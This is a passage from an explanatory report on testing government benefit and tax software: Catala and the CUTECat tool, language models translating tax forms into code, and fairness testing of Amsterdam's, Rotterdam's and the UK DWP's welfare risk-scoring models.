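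Conventional code usually hides conflicts and gaps in the rules, because the program follows the first branch that fits, or uses a default if none does. In Catala, a conflict or gap stops the calculation, so someone has to deal with it. Merigoux and colleagues also found an error in the government's program while translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala.

### Generating a test for every path

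Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to search Catala programs for conflicts, gaps and crashes. They explain it with an invented income tax. The general rate is 20 per cent, but households with an income of $10,000 or less pay 10 per cent, and households with three or more children pay 15 per cent.

The invented law doesn't specify what a poor household with three children should pay. On an income of $9,000, it would owe $900 at one rate and $1,350 at the other. A programmer who happened to check income first would apply the lower rate, perhaps without noticing there was a choice.

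CUTECat finds the problem by concolic execution, a combination of concrete and symbolic execution. It runs the program on actual figures and records each condition that determined the route through the code. It then reverses one condition and asks a solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of constraints, for figures that would take the new route. In the tax example this produces four tests:

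1. CUTECat starts with an income of $0 and no children. Only the low-income exception applies, and the tax is $0.
2. It keeps the low income but asks for three or more children. The solver suggests $0 and three children. Both exceptions apply, and the program reports a conflict.
3. It asks for an income above $10,000 and fewer than three children. The solver suggests $10,000.01 and two children, and the tax at the general rate is $2,000.
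4. It keeps the higher income and asks for three or more children. Only the large-family exception applies, and the tax is $1,500.

These four tests cover every route through the program. Random testing might need many attempts to find a rare combination, while concolic execution searches for one directly. CUTECat also tries to replace amounts such as $10,000.01 with round ones, because lawyers have to check the results by hand.

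The largest trial used a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules for tenants, which runs to 19,655 lines including the legal text. CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict, between the rules for people who share a home and those for people who rent a single bedroom. The statute doesn't say which rules apply to someone who shares a rented bedroom. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and had asked the relevant public administrations about it. The administrations thought the case unlikely and gave no interpretation.

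Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 faults in the housing program, one at a time, by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20, in an average of about half a second each. But the researchers chose faults that create conflicts or gaps, which are what CUTECat checks for. If someone had typed 15 per cent where the law sets 16, the program would have run normally and CUTECat would have reported nothing unusual.

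The oracle problem remains because CUTECat generates the inputs and records the program's output, but a person still has to decide whether each amount is right. At five minutes per test, a lawyer would need about 15,500 hours to check all 186,390 tests, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Some of that time would be spent on impossible cases, such as households in overseas territories that are assigned to the wrong housing zone. CUTECat also only partly handles dates and lists, which are common in benefit rules. An agency would probably do best to have lawyers check every conflict and gap, plus a sample of the ordinary results.

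### Translating law into code with language models

Writing law as code by hand is slow. Direct File, the US tax authority's free filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Earlier attempts to automate the work had little success. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) reports that the complexity of the tax code could "overwhelm" the language-processing software of the time.

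Language models made translating law into code much easier, but the early results were erratic. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write code for three tax calculations. Its top-ranked attempts were between 43 and 100 per cent accurate when it did not have the previous year's program to work from. Similarity to reference code was a poor guide to correctness. On one measure, a program with the wrong tax calculations scored 0.972 and a correct one 0.977. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, cite a trial in which GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala 88.8 per cent of the time, but "valid" means only that the code followed the language's grammar.

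Newer models do far better. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) gave models US federal and state tax forms with their official instructions. Taxpayers calculate many of the cells in a form from earlier cells, and the model wrote a small function for each calculated cell. Han and colleagues then ran the program on example returns for which they knew the correct value of every cell. If a cell was wrong, the model rewrote its function and the program ran again, for up to 20 rounds. Finally, they tested the program on accountant-prepared returns that the model had not seen while writing or repairing the code.

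The researchers compared this method, also called Law and Order, with two simpler ones. In one-pass translation, the model writes the program once, without later repairs. In self-debugging, the model receives the results of running its code and chooses how to revise it. The table gives the share of unseen 2025 returns that each program got completely right.

| Model | One-pass translation | Self-debugging | Law and Order |
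|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Law and Order did better than self-debugging for only one of the seven models. The two methods tied for three, and self-debugging did better for the other three. The paper's summary compares 100 per cent for Law and Order with 66 per cent for "the most advanced LLM", but GPT-6 scored that 66 per cent by filling in returns itself, with web search and no program. When GPT-6 wrote a program, it scored 95 per cent on the first attempt. Most of its gain therefore came from writing the law as code, and any reasonable repair method could supply the rest.

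GPT-6 got all the 2024 returns right in one pass. Self-debugging then reduced its score to 86.3 per cent, so repairs can damage a working program. GPT-5.5 did much better with self-debugging (72.5 per cent) than with Law and Order (35.3 per cent), the reverse of its 2025 result. The main cause was an error in one cell, the refund calculation, which made every return with a refund due wrong.

It is unclear how many returns these percentages are based on. Han and colleagues report testing on 51 returns, which fits their 2024 figures but not the 2025 figures in the table, since 95 per cent of 51 is not a whole number. The 2025 figures fit 40 returns, and the results for models working without a program fit 50, so the headline comparison between 66 and 100 per cent may involve different sets of returns. Even 40 correct returns out of 40 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about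 7 per cent. The 51 returns also left about 27 per cent of the program's branches untested.

For 50 randomly chosen cells, Han and colleagues also used an AI coding tool to try to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's version would match the reference version for every possible input. The tool proved this for 43 cells and found inputs that gave different answers for the other seven. Opus was wrong in six of those. In one of the six, its code looked for the label "SpouseDOB" when the form's data used "SpouseDOB:" with a colon, so an older spouse never received an age exemption. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it gave widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the instructions said $200,000. A test that only counted matches would have marked Opus's correct program as faulty here.

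*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a method that needs no reference version. It compares several translations of the same law and turns their logical differences into borderline cases, so a lawyer has to review only the cases where the translations give different results. This uses the lawyer's time well, but it will miss any mistake that all the translations share, which is a real risk if the same model wrote them all.

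The results for tax forms probably overstate how well models would translate statutes. Officials have already turned the statute into numbered steps for ordinary taxpayers, and Han and colleagues chose forms partly because they require much less interpretation. Even a perfect translation of a form will repeat any errors the form makes in stating the Act.

### What no test can settle

Heydari and Leowald call the difference between a law and its coded version the specification gap. Part of this gap comes from ordinary mistakes, which better testing can reduce. The rest exists because the law does not give a single answer.

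Some statutory words are open to interpretation. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about toy cars, bicycles or a tank on a war memorial. Benefit law has many such terms, including the "reasonable excuse" that an Australian claimant needed for a missed appointment. A tester can check what the program does once someone has recorded whether there was an excuse, but no test can show whether a late bus should count as one.

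Heydari and Leowald expect this area of doubt to shrink as courts decide more cases, since each ruling gives testers another settled answer. This is plausible in areas of law with frequent appeals, but it will happen more slowly in benefits, where most disputes end inside the agency and create no precedent. Rulings can also change settled answers. A program that applied the Dutch all-or-nothing recovery rule would have passed a test in 2018 and failed the same test after the court changed its position in October 2019.

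Where a statute provides that an official "may" cancel a payment, the decision is discretionary, so testers have no correct output to compare with the program's. They can still check that the program stops and passes the case to an official, and that the official can choose either result, but they can't check whether the official chooses well.

Someone must also have the authority to choose between possible readings. Goutagny and colleagues insist that lawyers, not programmers, should resolve conflicts such as the one over poor households with three children, and suggest that precedent might favour the lower rate. But an agency's lawyers can only advise. The official legally responsible for the decision has to adopt a reading, and a court can reject it. When nobody with authority will choose, as with the shared bedrooms in France, the programmer must either leave the program unable to decide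 the claim or make the choice alone.

Agencies could at least record each of these choices beside the code it affects, with the legal advice and the name of the official who approved the choice. An entry for Robodebt's averaging rule would have had to include the 2014 legal advice that questioned it.

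## How do you test a statistical risk score?

Testers have to look at many claims and count how often a risk score leads officials to investigate people whose claims are in order, and record who those people are. A single claim is not enough, because a high score may still be reasonable when the claim turns out to be in order, just as a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain may be reasonable when the day stays dry. A benefit calculation can be checked one claim at a time because the statute usually gives a correct amount for each.

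Amsterdam tested its risk score more openly than most governments. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review. It later gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own records. The journalists published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### How Smart Check worked

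An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

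Smart Check used 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and whether the person had claimed before. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff could see what raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, one enforcement officer then checked whether the case merited investigation, another investigated it, and an official in a different department decided the claim.

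The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff had labelled an application "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The label also did not mean fraud, since an honest person can make a serious mistake on a form. More than half of the training cases had the label, although in ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

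### Four ways to count errors

A false positive here is a person whom the model flagged but whose application was in order. The table shows four measures for the first version of Smart Check, three of which are based on false positives.

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
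| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those whose applications were in order | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes. An official could have defended the model by quoting only that rate, and a critic could have quoted any of the other measures.

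The base rates, meaning the share of each group that really had a problem, can be worked out from the table. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.403, so about 40 per cent of the group had nothing wrong and about 60 per cent had a problem. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 divided by 25.86 is 0.530, so the base rate is about 47 per cent. The rest is easier to follow with 1,000 people in each group.

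| Out of 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Had a problem, flagged | 353 | 209 |
| Had a problem, missed | 244 | 261 |
| In order, wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| In order, left alone | 226 | 393 |

These base rates describe the cases in the test and are far too high for Amsterdam's applicants in general. Suppose that only 70 of 1,000 Dutch applicants have a problem, in line with the 7 per cent that caseworkers flagged, and that the model distinguishes applications with problems from those without as well as it did in the test. It would flag 31 of the 70, along with 240 of the 930 whose applications were in order. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test.

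### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose the city adjusts the model until it flags 400 people in every 1,000 from each group, 140 of them wrongly. Both groups then have the same flag rate (40 per cent), false discovery rate (35 per cent) and false positive share (14 per cent). But their false positive rates differ, because 403 of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, compared with 530 of the Dutch. The rate is 140 out of 403, or 35 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants and 140 out of 530, or 26 per cent, for Dutch applicants.

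No further adjustment can remove this difference while keeping the other three measures equal. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group whose applications were in order. If the share of applications in order differs between two groups, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false positive share unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. No real model is that good, so an agency has to choose which measures to make equal.

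Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The city argued that the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. This choice is defensible, but in the example above, an applicant who filled in every form correctly would still be more likely to be investigated if she were not Dutch. The false positive rate describes her risk, and it is probably the measure she would choose.

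The four gaps cannot all be closed completely, but they can all shrink together if the model gets better at prediction. The arithmetic therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias under one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Suppose more complete records allowed the model to wrongly flag 150 non-Dutch applicants in 1,000 instead of 177, and to catch 269 Dutch applicants with a problem instead of 209, with everything else unchanged.

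| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | With better records |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |

An agency faces this trade-off when it has no better information and can only move the threshold. If Amsterdam had raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants, it would have wrongly flagged fewer of them. But those still flagged would have had the highest scores, so a larger share of their flags would probably have been correct, and the gap in the false discovery rate would have widened. Better data is the only remedy that could help everyone, but officials who hear that trade-offs are inevitable may stop looking for it.

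### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tried the model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model's 15 features had not been enough to prevent bias, because other features can vary with them.

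The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases with a problem, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse for cases without a problem. This made the association in the training data between problems and features common among non-Western applicants much weaker, and the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. But the gap in their false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

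In mid-2023 Amsterdam piloted the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, and investigators found problems about as often as before. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with.

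The model flagged too many applicants because its designers had trained it on cases in which more than half had a problem. This made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have helped. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of applicants and half of the 1,600 were women, a 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent, the same relative difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An agency that reports "22 per cent more likely" should therefore publish the counts as well, so that readers can judge whether chance could explain the difference.

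Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August 2023, but the city's register entry gives April to July. The later dates are more likely, because officials apparently wrote that part of the entry in advance. It refers to a decision to be made once the pilot is complete. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, which is probably a mistake. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim that the model can judge applications better than a member of staff.

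### People nobody investigated

Smart Check's training data contained only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. Such data can mislead a model even if every investigation reached the right answer. Suppose caseworkers referred single people to investigators for any untidy form, but referred couples only when there were other warning signs. Investigators would find problems in a larger share of the couples they looked at, and a model trained on the results would score couples as riskier, even though the difference came from how caseworkers chose whom to refer.

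The same gap in the records affects the test. An agency can calculate the flag rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share from the outcomes of flagged cases and the size of each group, but for the false positive rate it must also know how many people in the group had nothing wrong, including those it never investigated. Amsterdam treated an unflagged application as in order if its caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it. The two false positive rates in the table therefore depend partly on the judgment of the caseworkers whose bias the city was trying to avoid.

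A random control sample solves this problem. The agency picks a small share of applications at random and investigates them the same way as the flagged ones, whatever their scores. The results show the true base rate, the problems the model missed and how much better the model does than chance. The agency will investigate some people only by chance, but every applicant has the same chance of being picked, and the sample can be small relative to the number of people the model will score.

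Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a control group for one of its models. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 a model has scored these requests for fraud risk and sent the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department mixes in requests from a control group and does not tell the employee which requests those are. This is good design because an employee who saw a high score might look harder for a reason to refuse.

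DWP reports that the model is about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. That ratio does not show how often the model is wrong. If employees refuse 2 per cent of the random requests and 6 per cent of the flagged ones, the model is three times better than chance, but 94 of every 100 people it flags are entitled to their money. If employees refuse 20 per cent and 60 per cent, the ratio is the same, but most of the flags are correct. A department with a control group can calculate both percentages and should publish them together.

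The control group also appears to have a narrow purpose. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, and had to infer the level from its wider fraud statistics. The estimate for 2024–25 ranged from zero to £60 million, which is too wide to determine what share of the fraud the model catches.

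### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that a model's false positive rate is 10 per cent for one group and 15 per cent for another. A tester who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where there is none, can use a standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases in each group.

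The false positive rate covers only people whose applications were in order, so all 680 must be such people. If 7 per cent of applications have a problem, the agency has to check about 730 people at random from each group to find 680 whose applications do not. If one group makes up only 5 per cent of applicants, a simple random sample would need more than 14,000 people to include enough of its members. The agency could instead sample more heavily from the smaller group, as long as it knows who belongs to it.

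Detecting smaller differences requires far larger samples. Telling 10 per cent from 12 per cent takes about 3,800 cases per group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned the city that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He was right, and the formula shows that such unfairness would be hard to detect. A group that made up 5 per cent of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have accounted for about 80 of them. A city may have too few applicants to test a model for every group that could be harmed, and it should then admit that it does not know whether the model is biased rather than report that it found no bias.

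### When the world changes

A model can also become less accurate after it passes its tests, which statisticians call drift. The applicants may change, for example when an employer closes and hundreds of people with savings claim for the first time. The law may change, so that an asset that used to disqualify people no longer does. People who cheat may learn what attracts attention. Smart Check's pre-pilot applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022, when pandemic restrictions applied for part of the time. The pilot took place more than a year later, so drift may explain some of its poor results.

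DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the department retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment identifies disparities. To notice a drop, an agency needs new outcomes from cases chosen independently of the model. If it retrains only on people the model flagged, the training data will omit the problems the old version missed. Checking a random sample of cases prevents this, so an agency should keep doing so for as long as it uses the model.

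### Racial disparity in US tax audits

The United States has a much larger programme of random checks. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, audits a random sample of returns to learn how much tax people underreport. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used these audits to test whether the agency's ordinary audits selected Black taxpayers at a higher rate than other taxpayers.

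The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from people's names and where they lived. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection methods did not use race. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers.

The random audits allowed Elzayn and colleagues to test other ways of selecting those claimants. If the agency had chosen the returns with the most underreported tax, it would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others. The racial disparity grew when the simulated model was set to minimise the false discovery rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax bill. It also grew when the model was set to predict wrongly claimed credits rather than all underreported tax. The choice of what to predict can therefore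 matter more than any later correction for bias. Amsterdam adjusted its training weights but kept "investigation-worthy" as the label.

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's own early work supported the finding. In September 2023 he announced that the agency would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the earned income credit and certain other credits, and would change how it selected returns. The agency had used random audits for decades, but it took outside researchers to estimate taxpayers' race and compare the rates.

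### Universal Credit

DWP has tested its advances model for fairness, but with much less data about the people the model flags. For each group, it compares the flag rate with the share of flagged requests that an employee then refuses. If every refusal was correct, this second figure is the opposite of the false discovery rate. The department treats a result as good when the group with the higher flag rate also has the higher refusal rate among flagged requests.

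In 2024–25 the model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals, but employees refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. The model therefore treated the two groups equally by the false discovery rate, but placed a heavier burden on foreign nationals by the false positive share, because it flagged more of them and was wrong equally often. It flagged people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44 and was also wrong about them more often, so these groups fared worse by both measures. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination but promised to retrain the model. In August 2026 a citizens' rights watchdog, IMA (2026), reported the department's assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain away the disparity, because Smart Check did not use nationality either.

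Age was the only characteristic the department tested that it recognised as legally protected. It has no results for sex, ethnicity or disability because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. It also compared claimants by nationality, but maintained that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This is misleading, since the Equality Act protects race and defines race to include nationality. An earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

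The model has directly saved a small amount, which Schofield told MPs was less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees refused. That is roughly 2,300 refusals a year, in a scheme that paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. The journalist Trendall (2026) asked DWP whether the model had saved more than it cost, but the department did not answer (*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). In its fairness assessment, the department credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in estimated advances fraud, but Schofield's letter attributes most of the improvement to other controls. In July 2026 the department sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

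DWP is now trying a model on a much larger task. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff should review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, and researchers have warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged. Four weeks before the report, an MP had asked in Parliament how many claims AI models referred for investigation and with what results for each protected group (Spencer and Greenwood, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The department replied that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures.

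Both statements can be true, because a review of whether a claim is correct is not formally a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements may not notice the difference. The test also gives DWP an opportunity it did not have with advances. Because it already reviews Universal Credit claims in large numbers, it could choose some at random, have staff review them without knowing how they were chosen, and collect equality data from everyone reviewed. It could then publish the four error measures with their counts before deciding whether to expand.

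### Should governments score people at all?

DWP argues that the alternatives to scoring are worse. Paying every advance unchecked would lose money to fraud, and demanding full evidence from every claimant would make honest people wait. Scoring concentrates the checks on a few claimants. When employees approve a request that the model flagged, the median delay is one day, but some people may wait much longer, and they may have no other money.

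Supporters of Smart Check argue that people are biased too. When Amsterdam closed the pilot, it returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. A model's errors are easier to measure and correct than a caseworker's.

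The opponents in Amsterdam included the people the model would have scored. The Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart objected to judging people by how others had behaved, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

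The council's argument about proportion seems the strongest of these, because an agency can test it. When the base rate is low, most flags are wrong unless the model is very accurate, so the case for scoring depends on what a wrong flag does to someone and how much the agency gains. A one-day delay might be acceptable if the gain were large, but saving under £5 million in three years is a weak reason to score more than a million requests a year. An unannounced home visit needs a much better reason, and Smart Check found problems no more reliably than the caseworkers did. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

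Caseworkers can be biased, but a city can measure and correct their errors without buying a model. Amsterdam could have continued the comparison it began in 2022, checked a random sample of applications each year and shown caseworkers where they went wrong.

De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a model would make as many mistakes as any other and would need the same tests to check that it did not overlook particular groups. But the people it wrongly flagged would receive a letter about a benefit they could not claim, rather than a visit from an investigator.

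## What makes a test result worth relying on?

After Amsterdam reweighted its training data, Smart Check passed the city's main fairness test but then failed in the live pilot. Both results were probably accurate, but the first described old applications, and the city needed to know about new ones.

Under a verified testing protocol, an agency decides what a test result will cover before anyone has a reason to prefer a particular outcome. If an agency wanted to buy a risk score to find errors in benefit claims, the protocol would have seven steps.

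1. State the claim and the pass mark. The agency might require that at least 30 of every 100 flagged claims contain an error. If it writes nothing down and the test finds errors in only 22, an official can still announce that the score does better than chance.
2. Hold back test cases. A program that merely stored the answers to 3,000 old claims would get all 3,000 right and be useless on the next one. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the output on those cases and leave the underlying fault alone, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out.
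3. Have someone independent run the test. Suppose the program gets 100 of 1,000 test claims wrong, and 60 of those have missing records. A supplier running its own test could drop the 60 as invalid and report an error rate of about 4 per cent instead of 10.
4. Publish the result with its uncertainty. A program that gets 45 of 50 claims right has scored 90 per cent, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. If it gets 450 of 500 right, the range narrows to between 87 and 92.
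5. Tie release to passing. Rotterdam had a script to check whether its welfare fraud score flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city never used the script, according to Lighthouse Reports, and ran the score for four years.
6. Name the changes that require a new test. These should include a new version of the model, a new threshold, a new source of data and an amendment to the law. The Australian benefit cancellations became unlawful without anyone touching the program. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audits of AI companies state their assumptions, and that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.
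7. Set a stopping rule. If a worthless model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one trial by luck, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one trial in ten. The agency should therefore fix the number of cases and retries beforehand, along with the harm that would end a trial early.

Amsterdam did some of these things. It set two criteria for the pilot, that the model should be unbiased and should do better than caseworkers. But nobody seems to have set a number for either criterion or a rule for ending the pilot. When the model failed on both, the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city ended the pilot instead. More data might have shown whether the reversed bias was chance, but real applicants would have faced the extra investigations in the meantime. If the city had written a rule before the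 pilot, it would have already decided how much of that risk to accept.

### What different kinds of access can reveal

An auditor can find only the faults that show up in the material the agency provides. Casper and colleagues distinguish between access to a system's outputs, to its inner workings, and to the surrounding material, such as source code, data and documents. The table adapts their categories to a government program.

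| Access | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Wrong answers on the cases tried; different answers for two people who differ in one respect | Failures on combinations nobody tried; the cause of a fault |
| Code and trained model | Doubtful inputs; rules that affect only rare cases | Whether the people flagged had done anything wrong |
| Data | Groups missing from the training cases; wrong labels; error rates for each group | Whether the law allows the use of the data |
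| Internal documents | Legal warnings, failed tests, tests nobody ran | Faults that nobody in the agency noticed |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should accept no less than testing a system's outputs, because this produces concrete evidence about the system itself and works on any type of model. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on the AI Act and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

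Auditors can miss problems if they see only a system's outputs. In Rotterdam, for example, no number of outputs would have revealed an unused bias script. The city's model also had 315 inputs. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more possible combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. Audit reports should therefore state what access the auditor had. A finding of no bias is much weaker if the auditor saw only outputs than if the auditor also had the model and the case outcomes.

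### Taking apart Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and officials typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores each year. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model. The city gave them the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file behind the charts turned out to contain the training records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the journalists decided to use the records and delete them after publication.

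The journalists ran two kinds of experiment. The simple one compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. In the controlled one, they made two copies of the whole dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This is metamorphic testing applied to a risk score. The journalists found more than 130 dependencies between inputs that had to change together. For example, a parent cannot have zero children.

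The two experiments could produce very different results. Parents appeared above the high-risk threshold at almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents tended to share. The gender gap instead grew when only gender changed, from 0.01 in the real records to almost 0.02, with women scoring higher on average in both, because other characteristics had partly hidden the effect. In this controlled test, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men.

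The main weakness was that the journalists did not know how past investigations had turned out. They could show that the model scored women higher, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. Age influenced the score more than any other input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

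The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data built to resemble the records, and the results were mostly similar. They also had to estimate the high-risk threshold. When they changed the data so that everyone was a migrant mother, about 26 per cent crossed the threshold calculated from the training data, but nearly 50 per cent crossed a lower threshold that they thought was closer to the one used in practice. The comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures. The results also apply only to the version used in 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained the model every year.

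Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. Its internal evaluation had found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means 50 per cent more violations among the people flagged, about 32 in every 100 of them had broken a rule. Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, so the journalists' 2023 investigation explained its failure to the public only after it had stopped selecting people. The Pulitzer Center nevertheless credits the investigation with forcing the city to suspend the model.

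### Sending the tests to Amsterdam

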